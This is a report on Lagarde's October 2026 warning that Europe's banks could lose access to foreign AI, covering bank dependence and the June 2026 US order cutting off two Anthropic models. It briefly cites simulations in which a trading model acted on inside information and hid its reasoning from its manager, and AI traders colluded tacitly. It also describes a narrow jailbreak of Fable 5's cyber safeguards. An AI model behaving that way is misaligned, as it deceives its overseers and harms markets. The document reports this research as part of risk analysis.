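# Lagarde's October 2026 warning that Europe could lose access to AI

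## What Lagarde warned of on 1 October 2026

On 1 October 2026 Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned that Europe's banks and other financial institutions could come to depend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) models whose supply other countries control. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and in June 2026 a US government order had already led to Europe abruptly losing access to two of them. Lagarde argued that Europe needs AI capabilities of its own. She spoke in Frankfurt, and the ECB published the speech as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The warning about access came after two others, about AI in trading and in cyberattacks.

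The ECB sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro and directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, known as significant banks. Its president also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), and Lagarde has held both posts since November 2019, according to the speakers' page for the ESRB's *Tenth annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board*. The ESRB monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It works closely with the euro area's central banks, the European Commission and national banking and market authorities, according to Central Banking's *‘Unpredictable’ risk driven by AI, geopolitics*. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give banks orders.

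Lagarde was giving the welcome address at the ESRB's annual conference, where the programme lists her as the board's chair (ESRB, 2026). "Warning" therefore has its everyday meaning here. The board adopts formal warnings and sends them to particular authorities, but a welcome address doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Lagarde was concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. How easily a bank can lose access to one depends on how the developer supplies it.

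With hosted access, the model runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company. The bank's software sends a request over the internet, such as a contract to summarise or code to check, and receives an answer. The developer can close the bank's account, refuse connections from a particular country or retire the version the bank built a service around. A government with legal authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things. The bank's own computers would keep running, but every process that calls the model would stop getting answers.

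Users can keep their own copy of an open-weight model. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, a bank can download the file and run the model on machines it owns or rents. The developer cannot take back the copy, which keeps working even as newer models surpass it. But the bank must find the compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) and the staff to secure and maintain the system, and it has no right to the developer's next version.

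The agencies reported that Lagarde compared the danger to a switch in someone else's hands. The comparison is almost literally true of hosted access but fits open-weight models less well, since a foreign developer or government can withhold the next model but has no simple way to turn off one already released.

### AI agents in financial markets

Lagarde began her speech with AI in financial markets. She said most of financial firms' current uses of AI give it little autonomy, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). AI agents, which can pursue a goal with limited human direction, are starting to change that. They are taking on more discretion in areas such as trading strategy and the search for weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on. The shift is at an early stage. Nearly nine in ten significant banks already use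 generative AI in some form, but only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

Even so small a share matters to a systemic risk board because the models are so similar. The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee has warned that firms relying on similar models could react to a shock in the same way and so reinforce price moves. Suppose that bad news arrives about a government's finances, and that many funds use models with much the same training. The models process the news in the same way and recommend selling. The selling pushes the price down, and the lower price becomes a further reason to sell. Each fund may have acted sensibly, and a supervisor who inspected them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Lagarde complained that AI is testing regulators' ability to see such risks, which build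 up across many institutions at once.

She also cited two strands of research on how AI systems behave when they trade. In one, a model playing a trader in a simulation acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In the other, AI trading programmes in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Such collusion would make enforcement harder, because investigators looking for a cartel usually look for messages between its members, and here there would be none. Both results come from simulations, however, so they show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would in a real market with compliance departments and real money.

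### Cyber risk

Lagarde's evidence on cyberattacks was about how quickly AI models are improving. In a test using a simulated attack of 32 steps, models from late 2025 could complete only part of the attack, while the latest models completed all of it, The Brussels Times reported. Completing the attack matters more than the number of steps suggests, because an intruder has to get into a network, gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine before doing serious damage. An attacker who fails at step 20 may achieve very little. The latest models can carry out the whole attack, at least against a simulated target. A bank with a security team actively trying to throw the intruder out would presumably be harder to attack.

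The ESRB has warned that, as AI advances, the time between the first attack on a flaw and widespread automated attacks on it could shrink from weeks to hours. Other organisations use that time to repair their systems. Banks test changes to critical software before installing them, so a few hours may not be enough. Lagarde noted the board's view that the cyber defences around critical financial systems need review and updating. She added that authorities should make sure that firms plan timely responses and work together where an attack could spread across the sector.

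In November 2026 Lagarde described AI-amplified cyber threats as her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), which cited Reuters. Losing access to foreign models seems to worry her less in the near term, but the two risks are linked. A model that can find and exploit a flaw can also help a bank's engineers find it before attackers do, and a bank that loses such a model while attackers keep theirs is worse off than if neither side had one.

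### Control of access to frontier models

The geopolitical part of the speech moved in four steps, and Lagarde did not claim the same certainty for all of them.

Lagarde said that development of the most advanced models is concentrated in the United States and China, according to an AFP article carried by Lecourrier.vn, *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026). A report by the Slovak agency SITA, published by 24hod.sk as *Európa potrebuje vlastnú umelú inteligenciu, varuje Christine Lagardová* (2026), lists OpenAI and Anthropic in the US and DeepSeek in China among the leading companies. Europe's exposure to the two countries differs somewhat. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, so a European bank can keep a copy, while OpenAI and Anthropic supply their most capable models through hosted access. A bank might have reasons to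 avoid a Chinese model, but the risk of suddenly losing a copy it already runs is not the main one.

Lagarde then said that European financial institutions *could become* highly dependent on these models. Every account of the speech includes that conditional wording, and she did not say that a euro-area bank would fail today if its AI supplier vanished. A bank that uses a hosted model to draft internal memos would lose some convenience if the service stopped, but it would lose something essential if it had also handed its fraud checks to the model and let the old system lapse. The warning becomes stronger as banks move towards that kind of dependence, and would be weak if they never did.

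Lagarde then argued that someone can restrict access. The obvious instrument is an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. She cited a US export-control directive of June 2026 covering two advanced models, which led their provider to suspend access and abruptly cut Europe off. Access to the general-use model returned some weeks later, but the other model remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. SITA's report identifies the provider as Anthropic and adds a second example from Lagarde's argument, the vetting of customers for a model from OpenAI. Lagarde said that the question of who controls access had been hypothetical until that summer.

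That is a fair reading of June, within limits. The episode showed that an order to one American company can end a service in Europe with little notice. It is much less useful for judging how likely another such order is, how long it would last, or whether Washington would ever use one to pressure Europe in particular.

Lagarde's argument ended with the recommendation that Europe develop its own AI capabilities and become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, so that its use of tools important to financial resilience does not depend on whether someone elsewhere switches them off. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported this in *欧洲央行行长拉加德：欧洲必须发展自身人工智能能力*. If a foreign supplier stopped serving Europe, banks could turn to a European model, provided that it was good enough. An indispensable place in the supply chain would instead protect access by deterrence, since a country that cut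 Europe off would risk losing something that its own AI industry needs from Europe.

Someone could accept the argument so far and still recommend a different remedy. Banks could keep older systems ready as a fallback, hold copies of open-weight models, use more suppliers, or refuse to let any critical service rely on a hosted model. These measures are cheaper and quicker than building a frontier AI industry, and they are much closer to a supervisor's ordinary work. But they cannot give a bank the best available model when its supplier has withdrawn it. The case for Lagarde's larger remedy therefore also depends on second-best AI not being good enough for the tasks that matter. The cyber part of her speech supports that premise better than the trading part does, because a bank using a slightly older model may earn only a little less from trading but may miss a security flaw that its attackers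 can find.

Lagarde cannot carry out the recommendation through either of her offices. The ECB does not run industrial policy or negotiate over export controls, and the ESRB can only warn and recommend. On this point she was in effect addressing the European Commission and national governments.

### National security and cooperation between rivals

She offered those governments a stronger reason than financial stability. She said that keeping access to frontier models will become a fundamental matter of national security, and that Europe must therefore develop its own capabilities. The Spanish agency EFE led with the remark, in an article that appeared as ABC Color's *Lagarde* (2026). The remark is a forecast about how important access will be, and a central banker has no special authority to make it. It also moves the subject into an area that the EU's treaties leave to each member state.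 A government that regards frontier models as a security asset has the same reason to secure them for itself and to keep them from others, which is roughly how the June restrictions came to affect Europe.

Lagarde closed by saying she truly hoped international cooperation on AI would emerge, according to AFP's report. She argued that even rival powers share an interest in keeping the most advanced models out of the wrong hands while preserving access for those who protect critical infrastructure. The idea goes back at least to June 2026, when she called for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) for the technology site The Next Web. Under the main nuclear treaty, of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to civil nuclear technology.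 Lagarde's hope similarly combines restrictions on dangerous models with assured access for defenders.

The kind of arrangement Lagarde described would still restrict supply. Somebody would have to decide which organisations count as defenders, and a European bank or payment system would have to qualify. In June the US administration vetted organisations alone. Under an international agreement, Europe would have a say in the criteria and perhaps some recourse when a decision went against it. It is doubtful that Washington and Beijing would accept such limits on their discretion, and Lagarde presented the idea only as a hope.

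### What was new in the speech

Two years earlier, on 26 September 2024, Lagarde had opened the same annual conference with *Technology as a new frontier for macroprudential policy* (Lagarde, 2024). Macroprudential policy is regulation aimed at the stability of the financial system as a whole. She began with its traditional concern, the safety of banks, and in particular cycles of boom and bust in real estate. Lagarde presented technology as a new area that such policy would have to cover. Central Banking headed its account of her remarks with the point that AI creates new vulnerabilities, and it named AI and a changing geopolitical landscape as the main themes of the conference's keynote speeches.

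In 2024, Lagarde was already discussing AI as a source of financial risk, and the conference agenda included geopolitics. Her October 2026 speech connected the two by adding the risk of losing access to AI to the risks from what AI might do. She dated the change to the summer of 2026, when the June order made losing access a practical concern.

Her doubts about supply are older than that. In April 2025, she said in a speech published by the ECB (2025) that Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access to new technologies developed overseas". She was discussing economic growth, and said the technology sector explained roughly two-thirds of the EU's lag behind the United States in productivity since about 2000. Uncertain access, she argued, was a further reason for Europe to reach the technological frontier itself. In Venice in June 2026, days after the cut-off, she called Europe deeply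 vulnerable and pointed to its reliance on a handful of companies in a single country, as the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *EU*. By mid-September, her message was that Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off, according to the headline of *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026). Several other members of the ECB's Governing Council, which sets its monetary policy, had made similar points, according to 钛媒体.

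The recommendation to build European AI was therefore familiar by October. The Frankfurt speech added lost access to the list of risks to the financial system, alongside herding in markets and fast-moving cyberattacks. All three arise from many institutions relying on the same few models, which supervisors call concentration risk. Losing an AI supplier is an operational problem for a single bank, but it becomes a matter for the ESRB if most of the large banks in the euro area lose the same supplier at once.

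## How euro-area banks depend on foreign AI

Lagarde told her audience in Frankfurt that nearly nine in ten significant banks use generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. This category includes frontier models, but the figure shows only how many banks use generative AI at all, not how exposed they are to foreign suppliers.

### Where the figure comes from

Nine days before Lagarde's speech, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in Amsterdam that 85% of ECB-supervised banks use generative AI and more than 90% use AI tools of some kind. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, repeats both numbers. Lagarde's figure, reported as about 90% in the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, is a little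 higher than Buch's 85%. She may have rounded up or had a newer count.

Both figures probably come from the ECB's annual data collection on innovative technologies, which covers the large banks it supervises, a little over a hundred in all. The ECB gathered the data through a separate digitalisation survey in 2022. Since 2023 it has used its short-term exercise, a set of templates that banks fill in for their supervisors. Banks report which technologies they use, such as AI, robotic process automation and distributed ledgers, and the ECB calculates adoption rates from their answers. These rates don't measure how much a bank uses a technology, so a bank with one chatbot for its staff counts the same as a bank with generative AI in fifty processes.

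Figures for banks' use of AI are easy to confuse because they cover different technologies and groups of banks. In February, the ECB supervisor Machado (2026) cited the same annual collection in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, reporting that more than 85% of large banks used AI. That figure covered AI in any form, including the statistical techniques that banks have used for years to score borrowers. By September, use of generative AI alone had reached 85%. The European Banking Authority, which drafts common rules for banks across the EU, reported in September 2025 that 92% of EU banks were using AI, according to banking.vision's *From AI pilot to contribution to results* (2026). That figure also covers AI of every kind, and it includes banks in EU countries outside the euro area.

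Because the share of banks that use AI is already close to 100%, the number of uses inside each bank is now a more informative measure of change. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a strong increase in AI use cases at European banks between 2023 and 2024, including credit scoring and fraud detection.

### Use and dependence

A bank depends on a model if losing it would interrupt an important service before the bank could replace the model. A bank can use a model thousands of times a day without depending on it, as long as it can still do the work the old way. It can also depend heavily on a model it uses only in rare emergencies, if nobody on the staff can do the job unaided.

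Banks are deploying generative AI mainly in three areas, according to Machado. In IT operations, it helps staff write code, maintain systems and handle technical incidents. In legal and document work, it reviews contracts, interprets regulation and helps draft internal policies. In front-line work, it supports customer service, relationship managers and staff looking up information. If banks lost access to AI, most of this work could wait for a while. Programmers would write code more slowly, and lawyers would read contracts themselves. Customer support would be affected sooner, because queues would start to grow within minutes, but this would still be a much smaller problem than a payment system outage.

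The most detailed public evidence on the more sensitive uses comes from workshops that ECB supervisors held with 13 banks from nine European countries between May and August 2025. Each workshop lasted three to four hours and covered AI in general, with a focus on credit scoring and fraud detection. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), these were about 67% of all the significant banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring in production and about 26% of those that had reported using it for fraud detection. This implies that only about 15 significant banks were running AI credit scoring at the time and about 38 were running AI fraud detection, far fewer than a headline adoption rate of 85% or more would suggest.

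None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. They relied on established machine-learning techniques such as gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules into one prediction. A bank can train such a model on its own records. Nine banks said they had developed their credit-scoring models in-house. Seven said the same of their fraud-detection models, while two worked with a partner. These systems would therefore have kept running if a foreign government had cut off every frontier model in the summer of 2025.

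Banks generally used the credit models to support human decisions, though some approved small retail loans automatically. The fraud models raised real-time alerts for investigators to follow up. Many banks kept their older lending tools alongside the new ones, at least initially, so they had a fallback.

Few of the thirteen banks had explicit fallback procedures in case their fraud-detection AI failed. Of the eight that described their external dependencies in credit scoring, three had not assessed them. Two of the eight that described their dependencies in fraud detection had not assessed theirs either. These findings are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB did not check as it would in an inspection. The banks were also willing to discuss their AI, so they are unlikely to be the worst prepared.

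The workshops are also more than a year old, and banks have since moved further into generative AI. People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that in February 2026 the ECB was running another set of workshops on how banks use generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Machado said the same month that supervisors would look more closely at generative AI to judge how material it is to banks and what risks it carries. So when Washington cut off two models in June, the ECB was still working out how much its banks relied on such technology.

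Dependence also varies with how much authority firms give to AI. Only 5% of asset managers let AI recommend investments or trade with some autonomy, and asset management is a different business from taking deposits and making payments. At the other 95%, a person still makes or approves the decisions and could presumably continue without the model, though more slowly. That may not last. The Brussels Times reported from the same speech that seven in ten EU securities-market firms expect to increase their investment in AI.

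Data on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, offer some evidence from outside finance of how quickly people hand work over. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether users work alongside the model or leave the task to it (automation). Automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a summary of research that the ECB published in November. Users of a public website are a poor stand-in for bank employees, but a bank that followed the same path would become more dependent on AI without raising the adoption rate, because it already counts as a user.

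### What a bank relies on

A bank that uses a frontier model relies on a stack of suppliers, and a different company or government may control each layer. The bottom layer is the specialised chips that perform the calculations. Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them out, developers run models on them, and software companies build the models into products that banks buy. The replacement times in the table are rough judgements for a large bank with strict controls on new technology.

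| Layer | Who can withdraw it | What the bank notices | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The designer, the manufacturer, or a government that controls exports | Installed chips keep working, but new orders and spare parts stop arriving | Years for an equivalent chip, with little effect in the first months |
| Cloud | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it | Everything the bank runs there stops, including models it built itself | Months to years |
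| Model | The developer, a cloud company that resells the model, or a government with authority over either | Every process that calls the model stops getting answers | Days to connect another model, weeks or months to test it |
| Software with a model built in | The software company, or whoever can cut off the model inside its product | One feature fails, or the whole product does | Days if the software company switches models, a year or more if the bank must replace the product |

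Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but losing access to new ones would take the longest to affect banks. American companies design most of the chips used for frontier AI, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A bank that could no longer buy new chips would still have its existing machines. It would run short of capacity as its needs grew and its equipment wore out, so it would have time to react.

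Cloud services are closer to a bank's daily business, and dependence on them makes the result about in-house models less reassuring. Most of the workshop banks developed their own models for credit and fraud, but cloud companies tended to host them. The largest cloud suppliers in Europe are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). An order against cloud services could stop a fraud model that a bank had trained on its own data, along with much else, even though an order against frontier models would not affect it. Keeping the data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin gives little protection, because a government can address its order to the parent company. Cutting off cloud services would be far more drastic than withholding one AI model, and would cause Europe larger problems than the loss of AI.

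A hosted model is the layer a bank could lose most quickly. Connecting to another one can take only a few changed lines of code, and a small technology company might do it in an afternoon. A bank has more to do, partly because its engineers have written long instructions to suit one model, and a different model may follow them differently. For example, the old model might have left a field blank when it could not find an interest rate in a contract, while the new one fills in a plausible guess that the bank's other systems accept. To find such differences, the bank has to run both models on the same documents or check the new model's output against past cases. It must also agree a contract with the new supplier, check where customer data will go and analyse the risks of using that supplier.

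A bank can most easily overlook its exposure at the software layer. A contract-review tool may come from a Dutch company that sends every document to an American model. The bank's list of suppliers shows the Dutch company, so the bank may think of the tool as European. If it has bought tools from three such companies, all three might fail at once. Supervisors call these chains sub-outsourcing, and Machado said that banks should take account of their risks. The ECB found that some workshop banks had begun checking the whole chain in detail. It listed these checks among emerging practices, so it presumably does not regard them as normal yet.

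### How concentrated the suppliers are

ECB officials agree that few companies supply generative AI to banks. Machado said that, unlike many traditional models, generative AI systems often come from a small number of major third-party providers, rely heavily on cloud infrastructure and are built on large general-purpose models whose workings users cannot fully see. Generative AI changes a bank's position mainly because the bank rents these models instead of making its own. Machado's concerns included lock-in, which occurs when a bank has adapted so much to one supplier's technology that leaving is slow and expensive. He urged banks to have alternatives, already tested, for cloud services that support critical functions.

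Another ECB speech that month described concentration among a few AI providers from outside the EU as a systemic vulnerability, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. According to the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk for companies and public authorities.

Machado did not name the providers behind these judgements or give the proportion of banks that use each one. Those proportions matter because a cut-off of one developer's models would be much more serious if 80% of significant banks relied on them than if 20% did. EconoTimes reported that one recommendation in the ECB's November research was for better data on how firms use AI.

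Smaller banks probably have less choice. A contribution on Czechia in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) predicts that many financial institutions there will rely on shared platforms, cloud services and other companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks), because the market is relatively small. Czechia is outside the euro area, but the same reasoning applies to small countries within it. A bank with a few hundred technical staff cannot build everything itself, and if other banks buy the same shared platform, they will all have the same supplier, whether or not they chose that supplier themselves.

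Some of the workshop banks spread the risk. A few ran language models themselves on a private cloud or kept distant back-up locations, and the ECB also noted the use of a model provider based in the EU. Another arrangement combined an internally developed model with external models from separate providers, to share the workload and keep the service running if one failed. The protection these measures give depends on what causes the failure.

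### Why a second American supplier may not help

Companies that rely on one supplier are usually advised to find a second. A bank that uses an Anthropic model for its documents and keeps a tested connection to an OpenAI model is much better protected against problems at either company, such as an outage, a bankruptcy or a steep price rise. These problems are largely independent, so they are unlikely to hit both companies at once.

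A US government order breaks that independence because both companies must obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5% chance of failing for its own reasons in a given year. The chance that both fail is then 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), a twentieth of the risk with one supplier. Adding a 2% chance of an order that covers both raises the chance of losing both to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the order. A third and fourth American supplier would reduce the 0.25% further, but not the 2%.

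A second American supplier protects a bank if one company fails or if an order covers only that company's models. The June directive covered two models from one company, so a bank with a working connection to another American developer could have moved its work there. The bank could not do this under an order covering a whole class of models, such as all those above a certain level of capability.

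To be protected against a broad order, a bank needs at least one alternative that the issuing government can't reach at any layer that can stop quickly. A European developer's model running on an American cloud doesn't meet this requirement, because the US government could direct the order at the cloud company. A Chinese hosted model would put the bank within reach of another government. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines meets the requirement wherever its developer is based, because the only foreign layer left is the chips, which would keep working. The bank may have to accept a less capable model.

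### An illustration: one bank loses its model

A hypothetical bank uses a hosted frontier model to read 40,000 documents a day, including loan applications, invoices, payment instructions and customer letters. The model extracts the important facts and passes them to the bank's other systems. A trained employee would need three minutes for each document, so losing the model would create 2,000 hours of work a day, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for 250 people.

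In the first hour about 5,000 documents arrive and nobody reads them. The bank's engineers see error messages and reasonably assume that the supplier has an outage. Most outages end within hours, so the software keeps retrying and the documents wait in a queue. Customers notice nothing. The engineers lose some time because they can't tell a withdrawal from an outage until the supplier announces it.

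By the end of the first day, the bank knows that the model will not be available again soon. It finds 50 employees who know the work and can leave their usual jobs. Each reads 20 documents an hour, so together they read 8,000 a day, a fifth of what arrives. They start with payment instructions and anything with a legal deadline. If these urgent documents make up more than a fifth of the total, the bank starts to miss some of its essential obligations on the second day; otherwise it can meet them.

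The queue grows by 32,000 documents each working day and reaches 640,000 after a month (20 working days). Mortgage applicants have been waiting for weeks, and some have gone to another bank. The 50 employees are tired and make more mistakes, and nobody is doing their usual jobs. The bank now finishes testing a replacement model, which can read 50,000 documents a day. Since 40,000 new documents still arrive daily, the model can clear only 10,000 a day from the backlog. This takes another 64 working days, or about three months, so the one-month interruption disrupts the bank for about four months in total.

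The bank could have avoided the queue by keeping an older open-weight model on its own machines. If that model had reliably handled 80% of the documents and set the rest aside, staff would have had to read 8,000 documents a day, which is exactly what the 50 employees can manage. The older model is worse than the one the bank lost, but it is good enough for this task. The bank would have needed to have it ready before the cut-off, because testing it afterwards would have taken the same weeks as testing any other replacement.

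Three minutes is also an optimistic assumption, since it applies to someone who does the work every day. If the bank introduced the model three years ago and has since moved its document staff elsewhere, the people it calls back will be slower and there may not be 50 of them. Each staff reduction makes sense while the model works, so the bank becomes dependent on it without anyone deciding that it should, and discovers the lost capacity only when the model stops.

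### When many banks lose the same model

If 20 such banks lose the model on the same morning, they need 5,000 trained people between them, and 800,000 documents a day go unread. A single bank might hire temporary staff from an agency or pay another model developer for extra capacity. But 20 banks will call the same agencies and developers within hours of one another, as will every insurer, law firm and software company that has lost the same model. Developers have a limited number of chips to run hosted models, so one with more requests than it can serve will probably serve its existing customers first and make new ones wait.

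EU law requires banks to have an exit plan for suppliers that support important services. Any one of the 20 plans would seem credible to a supervisor who read it alone, but all 20 may name the same alternative developer, which may not have enough capacity to serve every bank at once.

The ECB's November research found that shared technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, EconoTimes reported. If a shared model became unavailable, one bank might lose its document reading, another its customer support and a third the assistant its programmers use to fix faults. Banks are also exposed through the businesses they deal with, according to the same research. A company that used the model to prepare its invoices might send them late, be paid late and miss a loan instalment while its bank was slow to respond to customers.

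The risk to the financial system depends on which services stop. A backlog of unread mortgage applications is expensive and annoying, but it doesn't cause a bank to fail. Payments and fraud checks, however, cannot wait. A bank that loses its fraud checks must either let payments through unchecked or hold them back, and if many banks held back payments on the same day, sound companies could run short of cash. Generative AI had not yet entered fraud detection at the banks that took part in the 2025 workshops. On that evidence, a cut-off of frontier models then would have been costly and disruptive but would not have threatened the financial system. That conclusion could change within a year or two.

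No single bank has much reason to guard against a loss of AI access that hits many banks at once. Keeping a fallback model costs money every year, and part of the benefit goes to other banks, which would face less competition for scarce capacity in a crisis. Choosing a less popular supplier also helps the system, but the bank that does so may get a worse model. Economists call such effects on others externalities, and they are a standard justification for regulation. The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee examined the externalities that AI creates in *AI and systemic risk* (2025). The committee called for a measured response that could include adjustments to prudential rules, which keep financial firms sound, according to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). To apply such rules to AI suppliers, supervisors would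 need to know which model is behind each important service at each bank, including the models inside other companies' software.

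## The June 2026 US order that cut off two AI models

The cut-off that Lagarde cited in Frankfurt began on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models down for everybody. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to organisations that the US government had cleared, and the first of these were American.

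### From the order to the restoration

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only that week. It is a restricted version of Mythos, which the company had limited to a few users because it feared what the model could do in a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. If people could get around them, the public model would come closer to Mythos.

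The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Frankfurt), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. Lutnick required an individual licence to supply either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes the passage. The requirement extended to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

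Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening. Customers had a few hours' notice at most, between Friday night and Saturday morning in Europe. Lagarde spoke about it in Venice a few days later, and a machine-translated report in Il Sole 24 Ore quotes her as saying that access had been suspended "for 90 minutes". The suspension lasted far longer, so the translation probably garbled a remark about how little warning there was.

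Lutnick did not explain in his letter what had gone wrong. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, which means wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had found the method, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the concern as much more serious than Anthropic did. Drawing on press reports, it says a US company warned senior officials that the bypass opened up the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown security flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

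Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company called this a narrow jailbreak and said no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders could check little of either account.

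Two further letters from Lutnick ended the restrictions. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States regained the model. The more dangerous model came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day, after the general public had been without it for a little over 18 days.

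### Whether Mythos 5 came back

Accounts of whether access was fully restored seem to contradict each other. Anthropic wrote in a note added to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 1 July that access to both models had been restored, but Lagarde said in October that the more sensitive model was still restricted.

The letter of 30 June lifted the legal restriction on both models, but Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so only approved users could regain access to it. Anthropic said in its fuller statement that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for US organisations, and that it would coordinate with officials to widen access to other US and foreign partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for supplying the model to selected organisations. The EU got access much later, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September.

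| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The general public | Organisations chosen by Anthropic |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
| By 10 September | Users worldwide | Approved organisations, now including the EU |

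Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government after the licence requirement ended on 30 June, apparently because of an earlier commitment. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but he gave no details. Foreign organisations' access to Mythos 5 still depended on Washington after the requirement ended.

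### How an export control reaches an online service

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. They also cover some transfers within the US. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the law can treat it as an export to France, known as a deemed export.

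Most of these controls are public rules, but the Commerce Department can also privately inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Officials had used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Because the letters need no public notice, neither Anthropic's customers nor European governments could anticipate this one.

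Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

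The department's power over a hosted model is doubtful. Anthropic would be transferring technology if it sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to Frankfurt, but with hosted access the weights stay on the supplier's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the supplier transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that authority.

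The department could reply that a model's answers can transfer its abilities abroad. In a process called distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how ordinary software is treated. An expert can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet giving a foreigner in the US that version does not count as a deemed export. This comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States. For a bank in Frankfurt, the department's own three opinions are the stronger objection to the argument.

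The essay also considers a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a particular answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled product. An order based on this theory might be easier to defend in court, and it would restrict what a model may tell foreigners without cutting off their access entirely. Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves rather than to particular answers.

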